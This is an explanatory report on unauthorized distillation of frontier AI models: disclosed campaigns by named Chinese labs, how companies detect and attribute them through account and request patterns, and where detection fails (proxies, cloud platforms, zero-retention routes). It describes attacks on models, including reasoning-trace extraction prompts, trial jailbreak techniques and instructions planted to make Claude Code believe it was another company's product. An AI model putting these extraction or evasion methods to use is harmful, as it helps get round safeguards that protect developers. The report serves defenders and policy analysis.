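# Undetected distillation campaigns against frontier AI models, and the lack of a shared registry of them

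## What a distillation campaign is, and which ones have been made public

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a standard machine learning method that companies use to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Since early 2025, American AI companies have also complained that rivals, most of them Chinese, open thousands of accounts under false names, send a leading model millions of requests and train competing models on the answers. The companies with the most to lose are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes GPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. The US government has backed their complaints, and the Chinese government rejects them. Outsiders learn of such an effort only when a company or government finds it and chooses to disclose it.

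### How distillation works

Take a small firm that wants a model to solve school algebra problems. Its engineers write 10,000 problems, send each one to a strong commercial model and store what comes back. One request together with its response is an exchange, so the firm now holds 10,000 exchanges. The engineers then show their own, weaker model each problem and train it to predict the teacher's answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For a problem x and a teacher's answer consisting of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student so as to lower the sum

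−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token, knowing the problem and the tokens before it. The sum falls as the teacher's wording becomes more probable for the student. Practitioners call this supervised fine-tuning. If it goes well, the student also solves problems outside the original 10,000.

A student model can learn a method from a teacher that writes out every step, but not from one that replies only "x = 4". This is why people who distill want the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, and why companies now often hide or summarize it. How much the trace adds is not fully settled. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post of 20 November 2026, describes an experiment in which two copies of one student learned from the same teacher, one from its exact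 traces and the other from the summaries that ordinary users see. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report on the post, says the student with the exact traces usually did better at first. After a further round of training, it stayed ahead only at the largest computing budget tested, and the other student did better with less computing.

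A teacher model can grade answers as well as write them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests that had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and traces them to the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that score well, so the student can learn from Claude without copying its text.

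Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* traces distillation to 2006, when Rich Caruana's team found that a small classifier could learn from labels produced by a larger one. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced the idea of teacher and student models in 2015. In 2019, researchers at Hugging Face distilled Google's language model BERT into DistilBERT, which was 40 percent smaller and 60 percent faster and kept 97 percent of BERT's performance. In October 2024, OpenAI was still encouraging customers to distill its leading models through its own interface and giving them instructions for doing so.

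Authorized distillation remains common. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published by an industry body that the large developers set up to work on safety, mentions smaller versions of flagship models and models adapted to specialized fields such as the life sciences. The brief is mainly about unauthorized distillation but is written so as not to discourage authorized uses. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions and released them for download.

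A good deal of distillation that nobody has clearly licensed falls between these cases and the alleged attacks. *The distillation panic*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, calls distilling closed commercial models a long-standing gray area. The newsletter's author builds the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, and those models learned from a mix of open and closed models. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese models whose weights anyone may download. In the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk's company xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology, and Musk began his answer by talking about what AI companies generally do.

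### What makes it unauthorized

The owner of the teacher model decides whether others may distill it. The three leading American companies all forbid customers to train direct competitors on their models' outputs. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, describes what the companies found as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) goes further and calls the practice intellectual property theft, though the rule it cites is also Google's own terms of service.

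Regional bans add a second prohibition. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese lab could not buy access under its own name, even at full price. A transfer station is a proxy service that resells access to a model and hides who the real user is. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes a gray market of these services, which Chinese firms use to get around the bans and make their requests harder to trace.

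Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the proxy services create thousands of accounts using false identities and fake or stolen credit cards, and that they also use access keys stolen from legitimate customers.

These wrongs differ in kind, but public argument tends to treat them as one. Paying with a stolen card is a crime whatever the buyer does with the answers. Ignoring a company's sales region or terms of service gives the company grounds to close the account and perhaps to sue. Neither shows that training on another model's outputs is illegal in itself, and China's Ministry of Commerce relies on this gap. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry replied on 9 September that the American accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely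 used technique. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) raises the moral counterargument that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models on pirated books and scraped articles. It also cites a South China Morning Post report that an American lab, Thinking Machines, generated early training data for its Inkling model with other models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

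"Unauthorized distillation" is the plainest name for distillation that violates the terms set by the teacher model's owner. Anthropic calls it "illicit", OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum call it "adversarial", and the security agencies call it "malicious". Google treats it as a form of "model extraction". The definitions also differ. Anthropic reserves its term for covert efforts on an industrial scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* applies its term to any systematic and unauthorized use of one model's outputs to help train another. A university group that openly collected a few thousand answers against the rules would meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

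A campaign is a coordinated effort by one actor to collect a model's outputs for training, usually across many accounts. The public disclosures show that this definition is hard to apply.

### The disclosures so far

OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It made its first detailed public accusation in a memo to the House select committee on China dated 12 February 2026. In the memo, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs and of finding new ways to disguise its collection (Taipei Times, 2026, carrying a Bloomberg report). In a passage quoted by Just Security, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to get access to American models.

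Google published its account on the same day and named nobody. It described distillation attempts by researchers and private companies around the world, and gave figures for only one case, a set of prompts that pressed Gemini to write its hidden reasoning in the user's language. That account does not support later claims that Google accused Chinese companies. Toner lists Google among three companies that reported attacks by Chinese firms, and Mahmood told the House committee in written testimony in April that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese companies. Mahmood's testimony does suggest that xAI has made its own accusations, and the security agencies list xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese firms distilled.

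Anthropic followed on 23 February with the first counts for named companies. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of a deliberate campaign in a memo quoted by ASIS International. In June, according to Techzine, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology group Alibaba of distillation. The three security agencies issued their joint advisory on 8 September, and Anthropic published its longer report the same month. OpenAI returned to the subject on 30 September, when it described a campaign it had stopped in July, and on 20 November it promised more details of other recent cases.

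The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives the fullest counts for the September post. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of that activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company gave no technical evidence for the attribution.

In the table, a dash marks an empty cell and does not mean zero.

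| Disclosed by | Named | Period of activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Model targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, memo to House committee, 12 Feb 2026 (Taipei Times) | DeepSeek | — | — | — | OpenAI's and other US models |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, 12 Feb 2026 | Nobody | — | Over 100,000 prompts, in one case | — | Gemini |
| Anthropic, 23 Feb 2026 | DeepSeek | — | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three labs | Claude |
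| Same | Moonshot | — | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds, within the 24,000 | Claude |
| Same | MiniMax | — | Over 13 million | Within the 24,000 | Claude |
| White House memo, Apr 2026 (ASIS International) | China | — | — | Tens of thousands | US models |
| Anthropic, June 2026 (Techzine) | Alibaba | — | 28.8 million | 25,000 | Claude |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, 8 Sept 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Since at least late 2024 | "Millions", holding billions of tokens | — | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok |
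| Anthropic, Sept 2026 | Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |
| Same | Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380, for one ten-day stretch | Claude, mainly Opus |
| Same | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | — | Claude Opus |
| Same | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273, for one ten-day stretch | Claude Opus, mainly 4.8 |
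| Same | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | Claude |
| Same | SenseTime, MiniMax | — | — | — | Claude; for MiniMax also OpenAI's models |
| OpenAI, 30 Sept 2026 (The Tribune) | People associated with Moonshot, for a core cluster | 1–28 July 2026 | 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July | Over 4,000 users on those two days; over 15,000 in a wider cluster | OpenAI's reasoning models |
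| OpenAI, 20 Nov 2026 (OKdiario) | DeepSeek; people linked to Moonshot | 2026 | — | Thousands to tens of thousands a week | OpenAI's models |

The agencies' row deserves some caution. They date DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the teacher models they list for that period include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which anyone can download from OpenAI for free and run, so collecting its outputs requires no account or transfer station. These slips don't refute the advisory, but they make its lists of models a poor basis for dating or counting anything.

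### Why the rows cannot be added up

The five figures in Anthropic's September report alone add up to about 190 million exchanges, but a total across all disclosures would not be meaningful, partly because disclosers don't all mean the same thing by "campaign."

Companies count campaigns differently. In February Anthropic counted one campaign per lab, while Google's case is one family of prompts. OpenAI's July campaign is a pattern of requests that OpenAI could not assign to a single actor, so it may be several campaigns in the sense defined above. Anthropic's entry for Zhipu (the company that the agencies call Z.AI) includes a large effort to harvest Claude's reasoning and a later one aimed at hacking skills. In the later effort, Zhipu's main teacher model was another American lab's top model, and Claude mostly graded the answers. Both American labs could report this later effort, and a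 reader would then count it twice.

Exchange counts are no more reliable as a measure. Anthropic gives three figures for Zhipu: 770,609 exchanges that passed through a process for cleaning up captured reasoning over ten days in June, more than 3 million attributed to Zhipu over the same ten days, and more than 3.4 million over 17 days. All three may be right, and which one measures the distillation depends on whether cleaning data counts as distillation. Some exchanges may not have been used to train a student model. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's replies, and kept at least some for training. Press reports also use inconsistent units. Techzine calls Anthropic's February exchanges "prompts" and the June ones "conversations", although one conversation can contain dozens of exchanges.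 The agencies also use tokens as a unit, and one exchange may contain a few tokens or many thousands.

Comparing campaigns by their number of accounts is also misleading. At its peak, Alibaba's operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account per day. The 16,000 requests that OpenAI counted on 24 and 25 July came from over 4,000 users, or about four each over two days. Part of the difference may reflect a change of tactics, but part surely comes from the counting method, since OpenAI's figure covers only requests that fit one extraction pattern. Reports also differ on what the figure of 15,000 users represents. Johnson describes the number of suspicious users rising to 15,000 by 28 July, while The Tribune describes a wider cluster that OpenAI identified on further investigation.

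OpenAI's weekly figures from November count the accounts it acted against, so an operator who replaces lost accounts can appear in them more than once. More than one lab can also use the same account. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in some of the accounts that Alibaba was using, because the labs rented from the same proxy networks.

The counts also cover different lengths of time, so the campaign with the larger total may have had the lower daily rate. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges are nearly double DeepSeek's 12.1 million, but DeepSeek's total covers 14 days, or about 860,000 exchanges a day. If Moonshot's covers all of May, June and July, it averaged about 250,000 a day.

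The periods covered by these disclosures also overlap. Some or all of the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June may be included in the 151 million it reported in September. The agencies' "millions" presumably include much of what Anthropic disclosed in February. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both observed someone taking hidden reasoning from one conversation and having the model write it out in another, and both companies linked the technique to Moonshot. The published accounts do not establish whether this was one operation using both companies' models or two separate operations.

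Counting accused companies is safer than counting exchanges. The table lists eight: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, Zhipu, StepFun, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The two longest lists, one from Anthropic and one from the agencies, appeared in the same month but do not match. Only Anthropic named Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies named StepFun, which is on neither of Anthropic's lists, and reported that it had distilled four versions of Claude between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic may not have seen the traffic, may have been unable to tie it to a company with the "high confidence" it requires before naming one, or may have known and had reasons to keep quiet. Outsiders can't tell which. A campaign that no company or agency has noticed would not appear in the table, so the table can't show how many of those there have been.

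## How a company finds a campaign in its own traffic

A company that runs a model keeps private records of which accounts sent requests, when and from which addresses, how they paid and, usually, what they asked. Anthropic and OpenAI based their disclosures on such records. In an earlier case, The Decoder reports, Microsoft's security team noticed in the autumn of 2024 that accounts were pulling large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated, suspected a link to DeepSeek and blocked the accounts.

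Investigators still work in roughly this order: they notice something odd about an account or a request, look for other accounts that share the oddity, try to work out who controls them, and close the accounts.

### What a single account gives away

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI tell companies to watch for new accounts that reach their maximum usage at once, subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their price, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large business. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* adds two more indicators from the advisory, which are use with no idle periods and sudden changes in the data that identify an account. Ordinary users sleep and take a while to find out what a new tool is good for, while someone collecting training data has a queue of prompts ready on the first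 day and, on a flat monthly fee, good reason to use up the allowance.

Many honest customers now use models heavily overnight too. PYMNTS's *Third-Party Agents Lose Access as Anthropic Tightens Claude Usage Rules* describes a developer whose AI agent handles email and schedules meetings. The agent sends requests all night and by morning has used more computing than most people use in a month. Thousands of subscribers run similar setups, so heavy overnight use alone is weak evidence of a distillation campaign.

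A campaign can also keep the usage of each account low. By Anthropic's counts, Alibaba's accounts averaged about 850 exchanges a day at the operation's peak, while Xiaomi's averaged about 13, which an office worker might have in a morning. Some of Xiaomi's accounts were surely busier than that, but an alarm set to catch Alibaba's accounts would have missed most of them.

### What the requests give away

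The wording of requests can also reveal a campaign. In February Anthropic published an approximation of one such prompt, in which the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with real data and complete reasoning. Any analyst might send this prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because it saw variations of it tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Alibaba's later operation was even more repetitive because its software attached one fixed instruction to every request.

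Companies look for such patterns with classifiers, programs that score a request or an account by how closely it resembles known examples. Repetition alone is weak evidence, because an insurance company that summarizes a million claims will also use one template a million times. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that behavioral rules can mistake a large business customer or somebody running benchmarks for a campaign, or mistake a campaign for one of them. It also helps to consider how the answers could be used. Anthropic, for example, looks for heavy volume in a few areas that are the most useful for training a model.

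Attempts to extract hidden reasoning are the most telling sign of a campaign, because few ordinary customers have reason to make thousands of them. Failed attempts also leave evidence. One lab sent Anthropic more than 12,000 trial requests, each using a different technique. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, and the lab then built a larger campaign on the few techniques that had worked. A company that detects the trial requests may be able to act before the main collection begins.

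OpenAI has published figures on how well its models resist attempts to extract their reasoning. According to OKdiario, it used six attacker models to launch automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses. Attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded 54 percent of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For the reasoning behind the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. OpenAI generated these attacks with its own tools. A company can overlook a real campaign even when its model refuses nearly every such attempt, so the results give little information about recall, the share of real campaigns that a company detects.

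Requests from real people are harder to recognize as part of a campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, and Xiaomi replayed its customers' past sessions. The customers wrote those prompts to deal with their own everyday problems, so there was no reason to expect the prompts to share a template or a topic.

Research on detecting model extraction from queries predates today's chatbots. *PRADA* (Juuti et al., 2019) introduced a detector for small image classifiers that checked whether the distances between a client's successive queries followed the pattern of normal use. It caught every attack known at the time with no false alarms. But this kind of detector only works if the attack comes through one client, and an operator with thousands of accounts can give each one a small, unremarkable share of the queries.

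### Tying accounts together

Investigators therefore look for accounts that seem to be run together. In the DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic described in February, the accounts shared payment methods, and their traffic had identical patterns and coordinated timing. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, in which one program spreads work across many accounts so that none is overloaded. Timing can expose such a program even when the accounts have nothing else in common. If 200 accounts draw prompts from one queue, they all stop in the same minute when the queue runs out and start again when somebody refills it.

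SecureWorld reports that the advisory's indicators include similar registration and payment details across accounts and frequent switching between models. According to the agencies, StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and balanced the load among them. Links between accounts vary in strength. Two accounts paid for with the same stolen card almost certainly have the same operator, but two that share an internet address may belong to different people at the same university.

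Operators know what investigators look for. The nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make requests appear to come from private homes. Each of these removes one kind of link between accounts. Moonshot's earlier campaign used several types of account and several routes to Claude, which Anthropic says made it harder to recognize as a single operation. But every extra account needs an identity and a means of payment, and gives the operator one more chance to accidentally reuse something that links it to the others.

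Sudden changes in traffic can reveal a link between accounts that their operator has hidden. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. If one group of accounts goes inactive and another takes up the same work within hours, an investigator has good reason to connect the two.

Linking accounts often leads only to a transfer station, a proxy service that may have many unrelated customers. One proxy network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. All of the accounts broke Anthropic's rules, but some of the people using them weren't training a model.

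### Why a careful company misses accounts

Campaign accounts are rare, which limits what any classifier can do. In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000,000 accounts, 5,000 of which belong to campaigns, and it can choose between a loose classifier and a strict one.

| | Loose classifier | Strict classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of campaign accounts it flags) | 90% | 60% |
| Share of legitimate accounts it flags | 1% | 0.01% |
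| Campaign accounts flagged | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Legitimate accounts flagged | 9,950 | About 100 |
| All accounts flagged | 14,450 | About 3,100 |
| Share of flagged accounts that belong to campaigns | 31% | 97% |
| Campaign accounts missed | 500 | 2,000 |

The loose classifier catches nine in ten campaign accounts and wrongly flags one in a hundred legitimate ones. Because there are 995,000 legitimate accounts, it wrongly flags 9,950 of them, about twice the total number of campaign accounts. If the company banned every flagged account, more than two thirds of those banned would be legitimate customers. The strict classifier is almost always right, but it misses 2,000 campaign accounts.

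In general, if b is the share of all accounts that belong to campaigns, r the recall and f the share of legitimate accounts wrongly flagged, then the share of flagged accounts that are guilty is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

When b is small, f has to be even smaller for most flags to be correct. If only 500 of the million accounts belonged to campaigns, 75 percent of the strict classifier's flags would be correct, compared with about 4 percent of the loose one's. A small campaign is therefore harder to act on than a large one, even with equally good tools.

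Banning an account benefits the company on average only if the probability that the account belongs to a campaign is above L / (L + G), where G is what the company gains by closing a campaign account and L is what it loses by closing a customer's. If L is ten times G, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. The strict classifier's list meets that threshold, but the loose classifier's does not. The threshold may be higher in practice, because G may be quite low when an operator who loses one account can open another. Lowering the threshold would catch more campaign accounts, but it would also catch customers, because the quietest campaign accounts look like them.

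A second, independent check eases the problem. Suppose the company keeps only those of the loose classifier's 14,450 accounts that it can tie to others by payment or timing. If this check keeps 80 percent of the campaign accounts and clears 99 percent of the legitimate ones, 3,600 campaign accounts and about 100 legitimate ones remain. Campaign accounts again make up 97 percent of the list, and recall is 72 percent instead of 60. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Both could flag a legitimate firm that runs hundreds of automated agents on one company card.

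### OpenAI's July case

OpenAI's account of the July campaign against its models shows how heavily detection depends on the operator sending too many requests. Activity began at low volume on 1 July. It jumped on 24 and 25 July, and OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that fit an extraction pattern. The Tribune reports that further investigation found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and that OpenAI had shut the operation down by 28 July.

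It isn't clear when OpenAI first noticed the activity. Johnson writes that the company spotted it, at a low level, on 1 July. OpenAI dates the "earliest observed activity" to the first week of July, but it could equally have found that activity in its logs after the spike. If Johnson is right, OpenAI let the activity run for more than three weeks. If OpenAI worked backward from the spike, it missed the activity until the volume rose, and it might never have noticed an operator who kept the volume low.

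Searching for activity related to the first finds raised the count from 4,000 users to 15,000. The requests that drew attention on those two days came from a little over a quarter of the users in the final cluster, but this fraction isn't a recall rate because the two counts cover different periods.

OpenAI did not say how many attempts succeeded, which models the operators targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI described the requests as attempts that were "not necessarily successful", so 16,000 is an upper limit on the number that worked. Tom's Hardware also reports that independent researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for related weaknesses in early July, for the paper *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. These tests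 took place during the campaign's quiet phase, and a detector looking for extraction might well flag them.

OpenAI banned or restricted the fraudulent accounts, tightened its signup controls and closed the weakness the operators had used. It also worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts whose traffic passed through their services.

### MiniMax, caught before its model came out

The MiniMax campaign, by far the largest of the three that Anthropic disclosed in February, focused on coding by AI agents and on using and coordinating software tools. Anthropic tied it to MiniMax through request metadata (such as a request's origin and time) and signs in the infrastructure, then compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans.

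Anthropic found this campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so it could watch the whole process, from data collection to product launch. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. SecureWorld reports that the agencies see the speed of the switch as evidence that MiniMax was watching for new releases and had its infrastructure ready. Independent customers would be unlikely to move so quickly in such numbers, so the switch also supports Anthropic's view that the accounts were under common control. It is weaker evidence that MiniMax controlled them, since any well-run reseller could switch models overnight.

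Anthropic has not said how long it watched the campaign before stopping it. Investigators who wait learn more about the operator and can find more of its accounts, but the operator keeps collecting answers in the meantime. A company that closes each account as soon as it finds it may never learn who the operator is.

### Putting a name to the accounts

Attribution, the judgment that a particular organization is behind a campaign, needs evidence beyond the links between accounts. For its February cases, Anthropic cites matching internet addresses, request metadata, signs in the infrastructure and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. Anthropic says it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. If these matches are sound, they are much better evidence than an internet address in Beijing. But Anthropic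 has not published the metadata, so nobody outside the company can check for a coincidence or a false identity.

In its September report, Anthropic likewise lists no domain names, network addresses or similar details that other defenders could look up for the distillation campaigns. It does list domain names and a network address for an unrelated network of fake dating apps. An obvious reason to withhold such details is that they would show the operators which of their habits had given them away.

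Some of the best evidence may lie in the conversations. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and run its training. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax inserted instructions meant to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's employees gave up on its Fable model and moved to other models because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. It presumably learned their reason from what they typed. A lab's requests for help with its internal systems can identify it far more clearly than its payment cards would, but a company can hardly publish its users' conversations as proof.

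OpenAI's case against Moonshot has the least published support. OpenAI gave no technical evidence in its post, and when CyberScoop, the security news site that Johnson writes for, asked for more, it declined "for security reasons". OpenAI attributes a core cluster of the activity to individuals "associated with" Moonshot. Johnson describes them as people working on Moonshot's behalf, but "associated with" could mean employment, a contract or something looser, and it does not establish that the company ordered the activity.

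Moonshot's best-known denial responds to a different accusation from OpenAI's. According to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), Michael Kratsios wrote on X on 22 July that the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its new Kimi K3 model. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot denied that month that K3 came from distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. K3 came out the week before Kratsios's post, and OpenAI recorded its spike on 24 and 25 July. The requests in that spike cannot have helped to train K3 as released, so Moonshot's denial and OpenAI's accusation could both be true.

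In September, the agencies repeated the charge about Fable, saying that Moonshot had extracted significant Fable 5 data for K3. In its report that month, Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or its more restricted Mythos models, and the only lab it describes as trying to distill Fable is Zhipu. It says that the requests Moonshot relayed went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models. The government may have information that Anthropic lacks or chose to leave out, or one of the two accounts may be wrong. This mismatch needs to be explained before the accounts can be treated as independent confirmation of each other.

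Chinese officials have rejected the accusations entirely. The Chinese embassy called the White House's April claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that, after the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, and that none of the six named companies responded to requests for comment. These replies do not address particular accounts or dates, but the accusers have published few such details.

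The agencies also say that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered them. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer awareness as an inference and present no direct evidence of state direction.

### Closing the accounts

Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organization before it acts, so that it can ban them all at once. If it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, it can also require users to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. Neither measure reliably keeps an operator out. Alibaba had its second pool ready, and in a separate case in May, Anthropic banned a platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude, and the operator returned within days.

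OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the pace rose sharply in the summer and that OpenAI now removes whole networks at once. The rise might mean more campaigns, better detection, or the same operators replacing their accounts faster. The number of closed accounts doesn't show which, or how many campaign accounts stayed open.

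新智元 compares network bans to collective punishment, because one exposed account gets every account connected to it banned. This makes the bans effective when the connections are real, but a mistaken connection cuts off a whole group of customers at once. Even if OpenAI's lists were as accurate as those of the strict classifier in the hypothetical example, a week with 10,000 closures would include about 300 accounts that had nothing to do with a campaign.

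If a company suspects an account of distillation but cannot prove it, the agencies recommend subtly altering the answers, for instance by reducing the depth of the reasoning, or sending the requests to a weaker model without informing the user. Since nobody loses an account, a company may be tempted to use the looser classifier. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing. There would be 9,950 such customers in the hypothetical example. Distillers may be better able to notice, since the agencies report that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures.

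## Where a company cannot see

All of these methods need records, and a company has full records only of requests that customers send to it directly. A lab can also get a model's answers through a cloud platform or a reseller, from its own customers' sessions, or from somebody who saved them earlier. The company sees less of this activity, and sometimes none of it. Its detection is weakest when a campaign is small or slow, or gets its answers second-hand.

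### Cloud platforms and aggregators

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sorts the clues to a campaign into four groups: what the requester asks for, the account and payment details behind the requests, the network they come from, and how the requester behaves over time. A developer that serves a model through its own API can see nearly all of this. But businesses can also use Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from several developers. Their requests go to AWS, so AWS has the clues and Anthropic may have few or none.

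AWS runs each developer's model on Bedrock in accounts that its own staff control. It markets this separation as a privacy feature, telling customers that developers therefore have no access to Bedrock's logs or to anyone's prompts and answers.

Some customers also ask for zero data retention, under which the provider may check each request as it arrives but stores nothing afterwards. A classifier can still block a prompt that demands hidden reasoning, but nobody can later compare that prompt with earlier ones or notice that 300 accounts used the same template. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* justifies storing data on the grounds that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many sessions and accounts, and checking each exchange separately will miss it.

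In June 2026 Anthropic therefore began to require 30 days' storage for Fable 5 and other models of its most capable class. Who holds the data depends on the route. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, AWS's *Data retention* and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the arrangements in late 2026 are these:

| Route to Claude | Who stores prompts and answers | For how long | Who may read them |
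|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API, Fable models | Anthropic | 30 days | Approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag |
| Claude Platform on AWS, Fable models | Anthropic | 30 days | Same |
| Bedrock, Fable models | AWS | Up to 30 days | AWS reviewers |
| Bedrock, Fable models, customers with a temporary exemption | Nobody, until the end of 2026 | — | Nobody |
| Bedrock, Opus 4.8 | Nobody | — | Nobody |

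The storage rule does not cover Opus models, the main targets of the campaigns in Anthropic's September report. AWS keeps no Opus 4.8 traffic, whatever setting a customer chooses.

Even for Fable, the data AWS stores remains with AWS. At the launch in June, Bedrock customers had to agree to share data with Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reports that this requirement lasted three days, until Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw the models, citing a US export control directive. Fable has since returned to Bedrock, and AWS now shares no customer content with developers. In April, AWS also told customers that it might share summary figures from its abuse classifiers with developers. Its November text no longer mentions this, so it is unclear whether developers still get those figures.

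Anthropic's planned replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will let customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts and will send any alert to the customer. This suits a bank that worries about stolen passwords, but if the customer were distilling, the alert would go to the distiller. Anthropic limits the program to eligible customers, and a lab's front company would presumably struggle to qualify. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that in August OpenAI announced a system for monitoring its own frontier models without keeping customers' prompts and outputs.

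Anthropic reported in February that distillers used proxy networks that spread traffic across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms. It did not say how much traffic went through each, and its counts of exchanges may leave out much of the cloud traffic.

The best-documented case of someone using zero retention to avoid detection involved covert access to Claude, not distillation. The platform that gave life-science researchers this access sent their requests through a zero-retention service. Anthropic started to investigate in May after its biology classifier blocked a grant application, and it could see more because the platform's developers used Claude for their own work through other accounts. After the ban, the platform's customers kept using Claude through partners with zero retention. A distiller with the same arrangement would be harder to find, because it would have no reason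 to trigger a biology classifier.

Aggregators such as OpenRouter give programmers one connection to many companies' models. They can forward requests under their own credentials, so the model's owner sees the aggregator and not the person behind it. They also split a customer's requests among several hosts. If a lab sends 30,000 requests for GPT-5.5, split equally among OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud and AWS, each host sees a customer of moderate size. The aggregator could connect all the requests to the same customer, but CNAS points out that aggregators have no obligation to share what they know, and that they earn more when customers send more requests.

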